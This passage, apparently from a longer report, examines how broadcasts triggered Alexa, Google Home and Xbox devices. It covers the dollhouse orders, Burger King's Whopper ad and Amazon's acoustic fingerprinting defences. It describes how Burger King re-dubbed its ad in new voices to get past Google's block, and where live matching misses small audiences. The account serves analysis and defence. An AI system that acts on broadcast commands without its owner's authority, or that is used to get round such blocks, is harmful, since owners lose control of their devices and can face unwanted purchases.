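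An Echo transcribes what follows the wake word, so the device also received less of the sentence than viewers did. It did not receive "I love the little girl, saying", which signaled to viewers that a quotation was coming. "Alexa", the subject of the quoted sentence, served as the wake word. That left "ordered me a dollhouse", which is very nearly a complete request.

Those words could have led to an attempted order in two ways. In the first, the recogniser transcribed "ordered" as "order". Alexa's recogniser combined the sound with estimates of what people are likely to say to Alexa, and people who have just said its name are far more likely to continue with "order me" than with "ordered me". In that case, the device made both a recognition error, by mistranscribing a word, and an addressee error, by acting on a remark that Patton had addressed to his co-presenter and the audience.

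In the second reading, the transcript was correct and the mistake came in the next step, intent matching. A system that has to handle "could you order", "I'd like to order" and "order me some" cannot require one exact wording. It may have given most weight to the verb and the product and little to the tense. In that case, "ordered me a dollhouse" would match the intent to buy, and the episode was an addressee error without any mishearing. Snopes' finding that "order" was the word that started a purchase fits both readings equally well, because Snopes did not report trying "ordered".

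A third possibility is that Patton said "order me" and most of the press misquoted him. Cobb quotes him that way, and so does IBTimes UK's *TV news anchor accidentally gets viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order dollhouses*. More likely, both slipped into the familiar form of a command, as others did. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) has "order" in the headline but "ordered" in the text, and Graham Cluley's *TV News anchor says ‘Alexa, buy me a dollhouse’ with predictable results…* changes the verb to "buy". If writers turned the sentence into a command without noticing, it would not be surprising if a speech recogniser did too.

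A log from one affected viewer could settle the question, since the app would show whether Alexa had transcribed "order" or "ordered". No such log is known. In January 2017, anyone with a recording of the programme and a few Echos could also have played them the remark and read the transcripts, but the same experiment today would test different software.

If the recogniser dropped a "d", a more accurate one would have prevented this incident. It would not have helped if Patton had quoted what Brooke says she asked, "Alexa can you please order me a dollhouse and some cookies?", because that sentence is a valid order even when transcribed correctly.

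### Using a command and mentioning one

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A woman who says "Shut the door" to her son uses the words to give a command. If the son later tells a friend, "My mother said, 'Shut the door'", he mentions the same words, and the friend doesn't act on them. The friend knows the difference from the phrase "my mother said", from the son's tone, and from the fact that he is obviously telling a story.

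If a device decides what to do only from the words that follow its wake word, it can't distinguish an owner ordering a dollhouse from a presenter quoting her, because both say the same words. It has to either accept both, in which case the quotation triggers it, or reject both, in which case the owner can't order anything.

A better detector would not help either, since a quoted command and a real one may sound identical. The device needs other information, such as the words before the wake word or the direction of the voice. Amazon later used the fact that a broadcast reaches many homes at once.

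Patton's remark was less like a command than most quotations are, because he was quoting a statement. The quotation was apparently made up, since none of the accounts from Dallas has Brooke saying that Alexa ordered her a dollhouse. A viewer could easily tell that he was joking about a news story, but the Echo did not transcribe the part of the sentence that made it a joke.

People can also set off a device without quoting anyone, just by saying its name when they talk about it. Both seem to have happened on American public radio ten months earlier.

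### The NPR broadcast of March 2016

National Public Radio (NPR) ran a story about the Echo and its assistant, Alexa, and listeners wrote in to say that the story had activated theirs. The presenter Rachel Martin read out some of their reports the following week, on 6 March, in NPR's *Listen Up* (2016). Roy Hagar's Alexa had reset his thermostat to 70 degrees. Jeff Finan's Echo, which stood right next to his radio, started playing an NPR news summary, and he had trouble hearing the story over it. A third listener, Marc-Paul Lee, wrote that his unit "started going crazy".

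*Listening To NPR Drives The Amazon Echo Insane* (Brueck, 2016) includes two phrases from the original story. One was "Alexa, give me a news bulletin", which the hosts gave as an example of what an owner might say. This is a mentioned command, and it would explain Finan's news summary well. The other was "Alexa can dim the lights", which describes what the product does and neither quotes nor gives a command. But without the wake word, the phrase becomes "can dim the lights", and a matcher that looks for a verb and a household appliance would find both.

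None of the three listeners reported that their lights had dimmed, so the second phrase may only have woken the devices. Brueck quotes nothing about heating that would explain Hagar's thermostat. A speaker in the programme may have given an example that included a temperature, or Alexa may have misheard something else.

The evidence is a little better than for San Diego, because NPR named its listeners and two of them described something specific that their devices did. But these are letters to a programme that treated the matter as a joke, and no logs accompanied them. Martin ended her item by jokingly telling Alexa, on air, to pledge "lots and lots of money" to the local station. She was addressing the devices in her listeners' homes, as Burger King did in earnest a year later.

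Hagar's case also differs from the dollhouse orders in that Alexa completed the action. By his account, the thermostat setting changed while he was listening to the radio. Alexa asked for confirmation before buying anything, but nothing in NPR's report suggests that it did so before changing the thermostat.

### What the spoken "yes" prevents

When asked about both dollhouse stories, Amazon pointed to the confirmation step and said customers could return physical products for free.

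The confirmation step mattered a lot because the other protections were optional. Voice purchasing was on by default, as the security writer Graham Cluley warned in the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*. Cobb found that an Echo set up according to its instructions was linked to his Amazon Prime account and ready to use its stored payment method and delivery address. In a home with these settings, the Echo needed only a "yes" after Patton's remark to place an order.

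This confirmation step protects quite well against accidental broadcasts. For an order to go through, the presenter has to say something that sounds like an order and then, several seconds later, after Alexa has described a product and its price, something that sounds like "yes". By then the presenter will usually have moved on to another subject.

If a programme did supply a stray "yes", however, it would probably do so in many homes at once, because Echos set off by the same programme would ask their questions at roughly the same time and pick up the same next sentence. Nearly every broadcast would therefore cause no orders by itself, but an unlucky one could cause many. Patton's impression that no order went through is more believable because his own programme would have had to supply the "yes".

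Cobb pointed out that someone could deliberately trigger a mass purchase by broadcasting the right words at the right time. He gave the example of expensive baby carriages, which are inconvenient to return, and wondered whether Amazon had any way to detect the pattern before the carriages arrived. He was speculating about an attack and cites no case in which anyone had tried it.

Saying "no" did not necessarily end the exchange either. When Cobb turned down a product, Alexa described another and offered to ship that instead, and he had to say something like "Alexa, stop" to end it. This is sensible behaviour for a shop, but when an Echo is responding to a television, each new offer is another that a stray "yes" could accept.

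If Brooke's account is accurate, the confirmation step failed in Dallas for a simpler reason. Alexa asked whether she wanted the dollhouse, and she said yes because she did want it. Her parents added a four-digit code afterwards.

The confirmation step can also fail when the device mistakes other speech for an answer. According to Amazon, this happened when Alexa sent the Portland conversation to Seattle. The confirmation had to pass through the same microphone and recogniser as the original mistake, in a room where people were still talking. A tap on a phone screen would have been a more independent check, though less convenient.

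An owner who discovered an unwanted order had to cancel it on Amazon's website or in its app, because the Echo could not cancel orders. Megan Neitzel tried as soon as she learned of hers, but the dollhouse had already shipped. She could still have returned it free of charge. There is no equivalent of a free return for the thermostats and door locks that Cobb listed among the things an Echo could control, and a household may not notice for hours that a radio programme has changed the heating.

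## Advertisements that give commands to viewers' devices

On 12 April 2017, three months after Jim Patton accidentally set off viewers' devices in the San Diego broadcast, Burger King ran a 15-second television advertisement that ended with a question to Google Home, Google's smart speaker. The company said it intended the speakers to answer. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have also set off their own customers' devices with advertisements, apparently by accident.

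### An advertisement for the speaker to finish

In *How Burger King Created the Longest 15-Second Ad in History*, Conick describes how the campaign began, relying largely on the recollections of Fernando Machado, then Burger King's head of brand management. David, a creative agency with an office in Miami, proposed a 15-second commercial that would last longer than its paid time because the viewer's speaker would keep talking about the Whopper. An agency employee played a cheap version to a Google Home, which lit up and read from Wikipedia's article on the burger. A Google advertisement had set off Google Home speakers in February, and Machado assumed that other agencies had noticed, so Burger King rushed the filming.

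In the finished version, an actor in a Burger King uniform says that 15 seconds is not enough time to explain all the fresh ingredients in a Whopper. He then leans into the camera and asks, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The wording is unusual because "What is a Whopper?" would have produced a definition of the word "whopper". Kell (2017) pointed out in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* that the opening phrase could also wake Android phones and tablets.

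Google Home answered with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article. For years that sentence had called the Whopper the signature hamburger of Burger King and its Australian franchise, Hungry Jack's, which would have been a poor ending for an advertisement about ingredients. A few days before the release, according to Fox News' *Wikipedia demands Burger King apologize after failed Google Home stunt*, the sentence changed to a description of a flame-grilled patty of "100% beef with no preservatives or fillers", followed by a list of toppings. The new text came from two accounts, "Burger King Corporation" and "Fermachado123". (Conick quotes the speaker at the agency's demonstration as listing ingredients, but the article did not open with a list at that point, so the quotation probably comes from a later version.)

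Burger King would neither confirm nor deny that Machado had edited the article, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers’ Google Home devices*. The account names prove little, because anyone can open a Wikipedia account in someone else's name. The timing is better evidence. Days before the public knew about the advertisement, someone added exactly the sentence it needed, so that person almost certainly knew about the campaign.

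### 12 April 2017

Journalists had the press release under an embargo until noon, and Burger King put the advertisement on YouTube just after that. Owners of Google Homes played the clip to their speakers, filmed the result and posted the videos. Many of the first speakers to respond were therefore played the advertisement on purpose, by people who wanted to see whether it would trigger them.

Before the advertisement's official release, a writer for The Verge changed Wikipedia's Whopper article as an experiment, and within minutes Google Home was reading out the new text. Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017) reports that this edit stayed up longer than any of the pranks that followed. Once the advertisement was public, other people added cyanide to the ingredients, called the burger "cancer-causing" and claimed that it contained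 rat meat, toenail clippings and a "medium-sized child". Conick reports a total of 104 edits between 12 and 14 April.

According to iNFOnews, Burger King told reporters that it was not responsible for the hostile edits and was trying to restore the definition it hoped to promote. The company thereby came close to admitting that it had edited the article, at least that day. Wikipedia then locked the page. By late afternoon the article included a long passage about changes to the burger's size and bread and the Whopper's frequent appearances in "corporate practical jokes and hoaxes".

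Google stopped the advertisement from working about three hours after its release, according to the Review-Journal, though Machado remembers it as less than two. A Google Home that heard the clip still lit up but did not answer, although it would answer a person who asked the same question. Google had therefore blocked the recording rather than the question. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that Google had apparently registered the advertisement's sound, as it did for its own commercials. Google did not comment, so this explanation is based on the speakers' behavior and press reporting.

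The campaign had already met its publicity goals, but Machado and the agency decided to continue. By his account, they went back to the studio, dubbed the advertisement with other voices and sent the new versions to television stations with hours to spare. Marketing Dive, citing the trade magazine Ad Age, reports instead that Burger King had similar versions ready beforehand. Commercial Archive's *Burger King redubs Connected Whopper ad, triggers Google devices again* reports at least three new versions, including one with a woman's voice and one with a high, squeaky voice.

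The altered advertisements ran that night during *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* and *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*. A Burger King spokeswoman said the next day that they "100% triggered" the speakers, and Business Insider's *Burger King is defying Google's attempt to stifle its latest ad* also describes them as successful. But Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, published the same day as the company's statement, says Google stopped the speakers from responding during Kimmel's show. Roberts may have known only about the block on the original recording. The new voices probably did get through, since a block on one recording gives no reason to expect a block on another, but the only figure for how well they worked comes from Burger King.

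Smallbones (2021), writing in The Signpost, a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, notes that it is unclear whether any potential customer heard Burger King's version of the article, because other people had changed the text by the time the advertisement ran on television. Television viewers that night could have heard it only if the advertisement got past Google's block and the article opened with the company's sentence at that moment. People who played the YouTube clip soon after noon were more likely to hear it, but they had chosen to watch the advertisement.

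### The owner's permission

Unlike Patton, the Burger King actor was talking to the smart speaker. He said its wake word and asked a question he wanted it to answer. The detector correctly recognized the wake word, and Google's servers looked up what he had asked about.

The mistake was therefore an authority error, because the actor had no permission from the owner to use the speaker and Google Home did not check for any. Software that could perfectly detect whether a sentence was meant for the device would have correctly accepted the command, since it was. A speaker that responded only to voices its owner had approved would have ignored it.

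A confirmation step like the one Alexa used for purchases would not have applied either, because asking about a hamburger is not a purchase. The owner had to listen to a few seconds of unwanted talk and lost control of a device in the house. Designers have little reason to make an assistant ask "Are you sure?" before it answers a factual question, and an owner who had to say "yes" each time would soon stop asking questions.

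Burger King's advertisement could start the speaker but could not control its answer. Google Home read from a web page that anyone could edit, so a stranger could make it tell people who had never visited the page that the burger contained cyanide. Commercial Archive makes a related point about Google, which changed what the speakers responded to while their owners were watching television. Most owners were probably glad that the advertisement no longer triggered their speakers, but neither company had asked for their permission.

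### Burger King's defence and the objections

José Cil, Burger King's president, said that the company wanted to "punch through that fourth wall", the imaginary barrier between actors and their audience (Silicon Republic, *OK Google, did Burger King just give you a flame-grilled burn?*, 2017). In a statement to The New York Times, which Digital Trends reproduces, he said that the company had considered how customers would see the approach and felt that "on balance" it was a very positive way to connect with them. This defends the advertisement by its likely effect on customers' feelings about Burger King, but leaves out Google Home owners who did not want to be customers.

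Burger King claimed that the campaign had 10.5 billion impressions, a measure that counts repeated and possible viewings, and valued the free press coverage at $135 million. Machado called it the most successful campaign in the company's history but would not give sales figures. The campaign won a Grand Prix at the Cannes advertising festival two months later. But when Machado left the company in 2021, the trade magazine PRWeek ranked the campaign first among his three biggest "misses", according to Smallbones.

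Jenny Olson, a marketing scholar at the University of Kansas, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*) that her first reaction was that the advertisement was clever, and that it had achieved its aim even if it didn't increase Whopper sales. Another marketing scholar, Saleem Alhabash of Michigan State University, described it as an extension of behavioural targeting, in which advertisers use people's online activity to choose which advertisements to show them. Both practices reduce privacy, but a website shows targeted advertisements in its own space, whereas Burger King used speakers that viewers had paid for.

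Greg Hedges, who worked on strategy at the voice agency Rain, objected in Digiday's *Watch out, Burger King’s using TV spots to trigger your Google Home* that Burger King's advertisement took control of the device away from its user. He compared it to an app that appears on a phone although the owner never downloaded it. Karsten Weide, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thought the joke could work only once. He told Conick that people had mostly forgiven Burger King because the advertisement was funny, but would come to hate brands that kept barging into their homes through their devices.

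In *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, Price (2017), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, wrote that Burger King had "hacked Google Home". The wake phrase lets owners control when the microphone sends sound to Google, and Burger King used it to activate the microphone without their involvement. Price warned that Google probably had transcripts of any intimate conversations held while the advertisement aired, and that police could obtain those records without a warrant under the legal doctrine of the time.

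The first half of this argument is sound, but the warning about transcripts seems exaggerated. A smart speaker uploads the few seconds around a request and stops when the request seems to be over. The advertisement ended with its question, so Google would mostly have received the actor's voice, along with anything people in the room said over it, which could include a private remark but hardly a whole conversation.

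Price also distinguished Burger King from the girl in Dallas, whose order he found funny, because the company had scripted its advertisement to take over other people's devices and then found a way around Google's fix. The workaround makes the case against Burger King worse. At noon the company might have claimed that it expected everyone to enjoy the joke, but by the evening it had read the complaints and knew that Google had blocked the recording, and it still broadcast new versions to get past the block.

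On 18 April, eleven Wikipedia editors signed an open letter accusing Burger King of putting advertising copy into the encyclopedia and hiding who had written it. Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose their employer and strongly discourages people from editing articles in which they have a personal stake. The editors asked Burger King for an apology and a list of any other accounts it used, and they also asked The Verge for an apology. According to Smallbones, Machado still owed the editors an apology in 2021.

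### The legal position in the United States

Roberts concluded the day after the broadcast that the stunt was outrageous but not illegal, and that the law did not seem to prevent other companies from copying it. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told him that the device's design was at fault because it let people other than the owner activate it. The group had already asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to examine whether such devices broke the law on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces, or the Wiretap Act, which restricts the interception of private conversations. The FTC declined to open an investigation.

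That complaint was about the companies that make the speakers. The FTC declined to comment when Roberts asked about a separate question, whether an advertiser may exploit the speakers. Roberts cites no court decision either way. His "not illegal" is a journalist's assessment of an untested question, and a court could have disagreed.

Although Price mentions hacking and malware, he does not name a law that Burger King broke. He writes that lawmakers may need to intervene if other advertisers follow, which suggests that he did not expect existing law to deal with the problem. He thought Congress was unlikely to act because the federal government had just repealed a set of internet privacy rules, so he looked to the states. His example was California, where legislators had introduced a bill after complaints that Samsung's televisions were listening to people in their living rooms.

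### Actors who talk to their own devices

In June 2014, before the Echo or Google Home was on sale, Microsoft ran an advertisement for its Xbox One games console with the actor Aaron Paul. He used voice commands to play a game, starting with "Xbox on". The console's Kinect sensor listened for that phrase through built-in microphones. Engadget's *Aaron Paul is messing with people's Xbox Ones* (2014) reports that several viewers complained on Twitter that the actor had switched on their consoles. The Drum's *Xbox One owners complain after new TV ad remotely activates their consoles* (2014) adds that owners could do little to prevent this except turn the Kinect off.

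CinemaBlend's *Xbox One Aaron Paul Ad Messing With Consoles* is a first-hand account of the advertisement switching on its writer's own Xbox while the writer was watching television. The writer was surprised mainly because "Xbox on" usually took three or four attempts in different accents. An actor who speaks clearly in a recording studio may well be easier to recognise than an owner calling across a room. The phrase that woke the Xbox was also the command, so a single match was enough to turn it on.

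Google made the same mistake before a much larger audience on 5 February 2017, during the Super Bowl. Its one-minute advertisement for Google Home showed people using the speaker around the house. According to HotHardware's *Triggered*, the actors said "Okay Google" half a dozen times, each time with a command such as turning on the hall lights. In *Google Home’s Super Bowl Ad Caused an Unexpected Activity*, Reisinger (2017) cites several owners who wrote on Twitter that the advertisement had activated their speakers.

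Accounts differ on what happened next. The Drum's *Google Super Bowl ad inadvertently triggers voice-activated Google Home speakers* (2017) reports that the speakers activated and played an error message apologising, while *Google’s Super Bowl Ad Accidentally Activated Many User’s Google Homes* (2017) reports that some carried out the command from the commercial. Both could be true, since a speaker can't turn on hall lights that aren't connected to it. The advertisement had run before, but the Super Bowl broadcast reached millions of people at once, which probably explains why so many complaints appeared on social media together. Nobody seems to have counted the speakers involved.

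Google evidently had no working block on its Super Bowl commercial in February, at least for some speakers. By April, according to Android Authority, it was registering the sound of its own commercials to block them, and it could do the same with Burger King's within hours. Google may have started doing this because of the Super Bowl, or it may already have had a system that failed that night.

The actors in both advertisements were talking to devices in their fictional homes. Paul wanted his Xbox to turn on, and the woman at her front door wanted light in her hall. A viewer's console or speaker that obeyed them made an addressee error, because it acted on words meant for another device. The effect on the viewer was much the same as in the Burger King case. But a company that triggers devices by accident has good reason to help prevent it, and a manufacturer can set its devices to ignore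 its own commercials before they air. Burger King wanted the devices to respond and worked against the people trying to prevent it.

### The cat-food order and the British ruling

On 5 October 2017, a British viewer saw an Amazon advertisement for the Echo Dot that began with a man saying, "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food". The Alexa in the advertisement replied that it had found the product and asked whether he would like to buy it. The viewer complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on complaints about British advertisements, saying that the commercial had caused their own Echo Dot to order cat food.

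The evidence here is much better than for the San Diego orders. Amazon confirmed to the ASA that the complainant's device had started an order for Purina cat food on the day in question, and that the customer had cancelled it immediately. Amazon had no obvious reason to concede this if it was untrue. The ASA accepted that the words in the advertisement had caused the device to start the order.

Amazon told the ASA that it marked its advertisements so that customers' devices would not respond to them. MediaWrites reports that Amazon gave the example of a Super Bowl commercial in which Alexa loses her voice and celebrities take her place. The marking must have failed in the complainant's home. Amazon said that, as a further safeguard, customers had to confirm purchases, and it would automatically cancel and refund any unconfirmed order.

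This description does not quite fit the usual confirmation step, because an order existed before anyone is known to have confirmed it, and Amazon would have cancelled it afterwards. The ruling does not explain how this happened. Perhaps Amazon recorded a provisional order as soon as Alexa found the product. If the Echo had instead mistaken another sound for a "yes", Amazon would presumably have treated the order as confirmed and delivered the cat food.

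The ASA considered the complaint under rule 1.2 of the British code for broadcast advertising, which requires advertisers to prepare their advertisements "with a sense of responsibility to the audience and to society". It rejected the complaint on the grounds that nobody could buy anything without the account owner's knowledge, even when the marking failed. Clearcast, which approves British television advertisements before broadcast, had accepted similar assurances from Amazon. The ruling cites no independent test of the safeguards. The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) calls it the ASA's first ruling on a voice assistant that a television advertisement had activated by accident.

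The ASA based its decision on whether the viewer could be made to pay, and did not treat the activation itself as a breach. Burger King's question would also have cost a British viewer nothing. But the rule is about how advertisers prepare their advertisements. Amazon had tried to keep its customers' devices from responding, whereas Burger King re-recorded its advertisement so that devices would respond.

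*Alexa, we have a problem*, a commentary by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, also expects intention to matter. The writer expects that the ASA would uphold a complaint against an advertiser who used the technique deliberately, on a large scale or repeatedly, and thinks that Trading Standards or the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforce consumer law, might become involved. No such case had come up when the commentary was written, and the writer doubted that one would, because consumers were unlikely to put up with such advertising.

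Television programmes can also broadcast commands. Lewis Silkin mentions that the creators of the animated comedy *South Park* had "a bit of fun" with Alexa and Google Assistant in 2017, but does not describe what viewers' devices did. Amazon and Google could not rely on such a programme's makers to mark the soundtrack. Amazon can prepare its devices for its own commercials because it has the recordings before they air. When the sound comes from a cat-food brand, a comedy show or Burger King, the device manufacturer may have nothing to compare it with until devices have already started to respond.

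## Recognising a broadcast by its sound

In September 2014, the year the Echo came out, Amazon applied for a patent on ways to make a device ignore commands from a television or radio. The patent, *Audible command filtering* (Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe, 2017), gives two reasons for doing this. Unwanted responses interfere with people's viewing, and an advertisement during a popular sporting event could wake so many devices at once that they overwhelm the server they connect to.

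The patent's main remedy is the acoustic fingerprint. If the sound around a wake word matches the fingerprint of a known advertisement, the device drops the command. This works whether an actor is talking to his own speaker or to the viewer's, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the words mean.

### How a fingerprint works

In January 2019, Amazon said it had based its matching on a published method, VentureBeat reported. The method comes from Haitsma and Kalker's *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System*, a 2002 Philips Research paper about identifying songs, for example by holding a mobile phone up to a car radio. Comparing two recordings exactly does not work for this, because a song on a CD and the same song in a compressed file sound alike but consist of quite different numbers. The code used to identify a recording therefore has to stay nearly the same when the sound does.

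Their algorithm cuts the sound into frames of 0.37 seconds. A new frame starts every 11.6 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap almost completely and it hardly matters where the cutting begins. In each frame the algorithm measures the energy in 33 frequency bands between 300 and 2,000 hertz. It then takes each pair of neighbouring bands, subtracts the energy of the higher band from that of the lower one, and checks whether the result has risen since the previous frame. If E(n,m) is the energy of band m in frame n, the bit for that band is

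F(n,m) = 1 if [E(n,m) − E(n,m+1)] − [E(n−1,m) − E(n−1,m+1)] > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The 33 bands give 32 bits per frame. A block of 256 frames, about three seconds of sound, gives 8,192 bits.

Suppose an advertisement's energies in five bands are 8, 4, 6, 2 and 4 in one frame and 10, 4, 8, 6 and 2 in the next.

| Neighbouring bands | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in first frame | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
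| Difference in second frame | 6 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| Change | +2 | −2 | −2 | +6 |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stored fingerprint is 1001. If the television in a living room is turned down, all the energies might be halved. Every difference is then halved too, but none changes sign, so the code is still 1001. The steady hum of a fridge also has little effect, because it adds about the same energy to both frames and cancels out of the differences.

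A sudden noise can flip a bit. If someone drops a spoon during the second frame and the noise adds 3 units of energy to the third band, the quieter recording gives 1011. One bit in four differs, or 25%. Haitsma and Kalker accept a match when fewer than 35% of the bits differ, so the recording would still match the advertisement.

Four bits are too few, because nearly a third of all random four-bit codes are also within one bit of 1001. With 8,192 bits, chance matches almost disappear. Two unrelated pieces of music differ in about half their bits. Haitsma and Kalker compared 100,000 random pairs of blocks and found that the share of differing bits had a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. They put the probability of a false match at 3.6 × 10⁻²⁰.

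They also distorted four short music excerpts, from Carl Orff to AC/DC, to see how much the fingerprints would change. Ordinary MP3 compression changed about 8% of the bits. A simulated mobile phone call with reception as poor as in a tunnel changed 25% to 32%, which still counts as a match. Playing the music 4% faster or slower changed 36% to 47%, too many for a match. The tests did not include a presenter's voice coming from a television across a room, so they are better evidence for the principle than for how well an Echo performs.

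### Advertisements that Amazon has in advance

Amazon stores the fingerprints of some of its own commercials on the Echo itself, so that ideally the device doesn't wake when they play. A larger set in the cloud catches others after the device has woken and started to send sound, and the servers then signal it to turn off. The cloud comparison also uses the words after the wake word, so it has more sound to compare.

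Schönherr and colleagues found the local set of fingerprints when they opened their first-generation Echo. It held up to 50, a limit they attribute to the device's processor. About 40 new ones arrived each week, mostly for Amazon advertisements then on the air. In May 2020, nine fingerprints from 2017 were still there, including one for a YouTube video about shopping lists on the Echo Show. Until the middle of that month, the entries had readable descriptions, so the researchers could look up some of the commercials and confirm that the Echo reported a "strong fingerprint match".

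The Echo also reported matches for commercials that were not in its database. Schönherr and colleagues question the technique's robustness because of this, but they do not say how often it happened. Amazon may use shorter fingerprints or a looser threshold than Haitsma and Kalker did. Some of these commercials might also have shared a piece of soundtrack with one in the database, so that the audio did match. A false match on a commercial does no harm, since the Echo should not respond to commercials anyway, but a false match on an owner's request would stop it from responding to the owner. An Amazon manager quoted by Entrepreneur described the difficulty as suppressing unintended wakes without rejecting real users.

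Other companies that say "Alexa" in their advertising can have it fingerprinted too. Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting*, an undated page of instructions for advertisers that was still online in August 2026, asks for the final audio at least 12 business days before a television campaign starts, or four for most online media. The three seconds before and after the wake word must contain distinguishable sound at about the same volume, so the process "will not work reliably" if an advertisement opens with "Alexa".

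This rule may explain the British cat-food order. That commercial began with "Alexa", so the sound just before the wake word would have been the end of whatever the channel showed before it. Amazon could not have included that sound in a fingerprint. But the ruling does not explain why the safeguard failed, and Amazon may not have had the rule in 2017.

The procedure depends on the advertiser's cooperation, which a company like Burger King would not have given.

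Apple and Google would not comment on their methods for Popular Science's 2019 article *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking*. Google's block on the original Whopper recording suggests that it used a similar method.

### Broadcasts that Amazon has not heard before

Amazon doesn't receive audio such as a talk-show host's jokes before it airs, so its servers recognise it by detecting that many Echos have picked up the same sound at nearly the same moment.

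The Amazon patent *Methods and devices for ignoring similar audio being received by a system* (Rosen, Rodehorst and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. When an Echo sends a request, the servers start to transcribe it and compute its fingerprint at the same time. They compare the fingerprint with those of other recent requests by calculating the fraction of bits that differ. If two requests arrived close together and this fraction is below a threshold, the servers treat them as recordings of the same sound. They can then stop the transcription, send both devices back to listening for the wake word and keep the fingerprint so that further copies match it straight away.

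One version of the procedure also checks that the two devices belong to different users, presumably so that an owner's command picked up by two Echos in the same house isn't mistaken for a broadcast. By January 2019, a request had to match those of at least two other customers, rather than just one, before Amazon's servers treated it as a possible "media event" and examined it more closely.

A popular question shouldn't trigger the block, because thousands of people asking for the score in the same minute have different voices and so produce different audio fingerprints. A joke on television produces matching fingerprints because every home hears the same audio.

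The servers must find the match before Alexa responds. They build each fingerprint as the sound arrives, and matching takes longer in a noisy room because the comparison needs more data. Haitsma and Kalker's three-second block lasts longer than the command "Alexa, order me a dollhouse". Amazon may need less than three seconds of sound when it is clear, but short commands still leave little time.

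Amazon said in a blog post of 2 February 2018, quoted in *Alexa Super Bowl Ad Didn’t Wake Up Your Echo*, that "as many as 80 to 90 percent" of devices would not respond to such broadcasts because of fingerprints made on the spot. Fortune (2018) also attributes the figure to this live matching. VentureBeat's account of the 2019 post instead attributes the same percentages to all the fingerprinting methods together. The earlier attribution is more likely to be right because it rests on a direct quotation.

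None of these accounts explains how Amazon measured the figure, and "as many as" suggests a good result rather than a typical one. Even at that rate, a joke that reached 100,000 Echos would get a response from 10,000 to 20,000 of them. After an episode of *South Park* in 2017, Echos across the United States reportedly added items to their owners' shopping lists, so either live matching was not yet in use or it missed a great many devices.

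In 2019, a Popular Science reporter played his Echo Dot a clip from Stephen Colbert's show in which Colbert says, "Alexa, buy 20 bundles of Bounty paper towels, overnight shipping!" The device woke briefly and turned off again. One would expect this if Amazon had kept the fingerprint from the original broadcast. Colbert really says "Alexa", so Amazon's servers would not have rejected the clip for lacking a wake word, but a single trial can't rule out other explanations.

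### A record of what was on television

Matching on the device protects privacy better than matching in the cloud, because the Echo can recognise the commercial without uploading any sound from the room. But Schönherr and colleagues found that a program on the Echo periodically collected the matches and sent them to Amazon. Each match shows that a particular recording was playing in a particular home. The researchers worry that Amazon could combine these reports with the matches made on its servers to build a profile of what a household watches.

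They did not find that Amazon had done so. The reports could also have a technical purpose, such as checking which fingerprints were still useful. A profile built this way would have large gaps, because Amazon compares fingerprints only when the Echo registers a possible wake word. A film in which nobody says anything like "Alexa" would not appear in it. Still, an owner who bought the speaker to play music and set timers would hardly expect it to report which commercials had been on.

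### Marking the advertisement instead

Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe also proposed adding an inaudible signal to the advertisement's soundtrack so that a device would ignore the wake word. The device could then recognise that signal instead of storing a fingerprint for every advertisement.

Whether Amazon has used such a signal is unconfirmed. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg in February 2018, "We do alter our Alexa advertisements", but would not explain how (quoted in The Loop's *Here’s why Alexa won’t light up during Amazon’s Super Bowl ad*, 2018). Amazon also told the British advertising regulator that it marked its commercials. Fingerprinting leaves the soundtrack unchanged, so it alone would not easily explain either statement. But Amazon's blog post about the Super Bowl commercial credited fingerprinting, and Schönherr and colleagues describe audio fingerprints on their Echo. The company may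 have used both methods, or its representatives may have described fingerprinting loosely.

In March 2019, Amazon's researchers announced a method for marking sound. Earlier techniques compared a hidden noise pattern with a stored copy, which worked poorly once a room distorted the sound. According to Slashdot's *Alexa Scientists Claim Audio Watermarking Technique Nearing 100% Accuracy*, the new method repeats the pattern several times within the recording and compares the repetitions with one another. They still match because the room distorts them all in similar ways. VentureBeat reported Amazon's claim of "almost perfect accuracy" with about two seconds of sound, even from more than 20 feet away. The method also needs the same amount of computing however many advertisements carry the mark, whereas a fingerprint search needs more as the database grows.

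Amazon said that this method "could complement" the fingerprinting then in use, which suggests that Amazon was not yet using it to protect commercials. The researchers also proposed marking everything an Echo plays, which might stop the device from waking itself. Amazon still tells advertisers that there is no reliable way to keep an Echo from responding to its own audio, and suggests replacing "Alexa" with a phrase such as "just ask". Marking would not have helped with the San Diego broadcast, because nobody at the station had planned to give a command.

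### Small audiences and private conversations

Live matching works best when the audience is large. VentureBeat reports that the servers compare each request with only a fraction of the others arriving at about the same time. If that fraction were, for example, one in ten, and a national programme woke 10,000 Echos, each request would match about a thousand others. If a local presenter's remark woke only ten, each request would match about one on average, which is fewer than the two required. Such a system could miss a remark like Jim Patton's, which produced only a handful of known complaints.

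The first devices to respond are the least protected, because a new remark has no fingerprint until several devices have sent in its audio. Streaming makes this worse, because the devices of viewers who start the same episode on different evenings do not send matching sound at the same time, and Amazon keeps only a small store of recent fingerprints.

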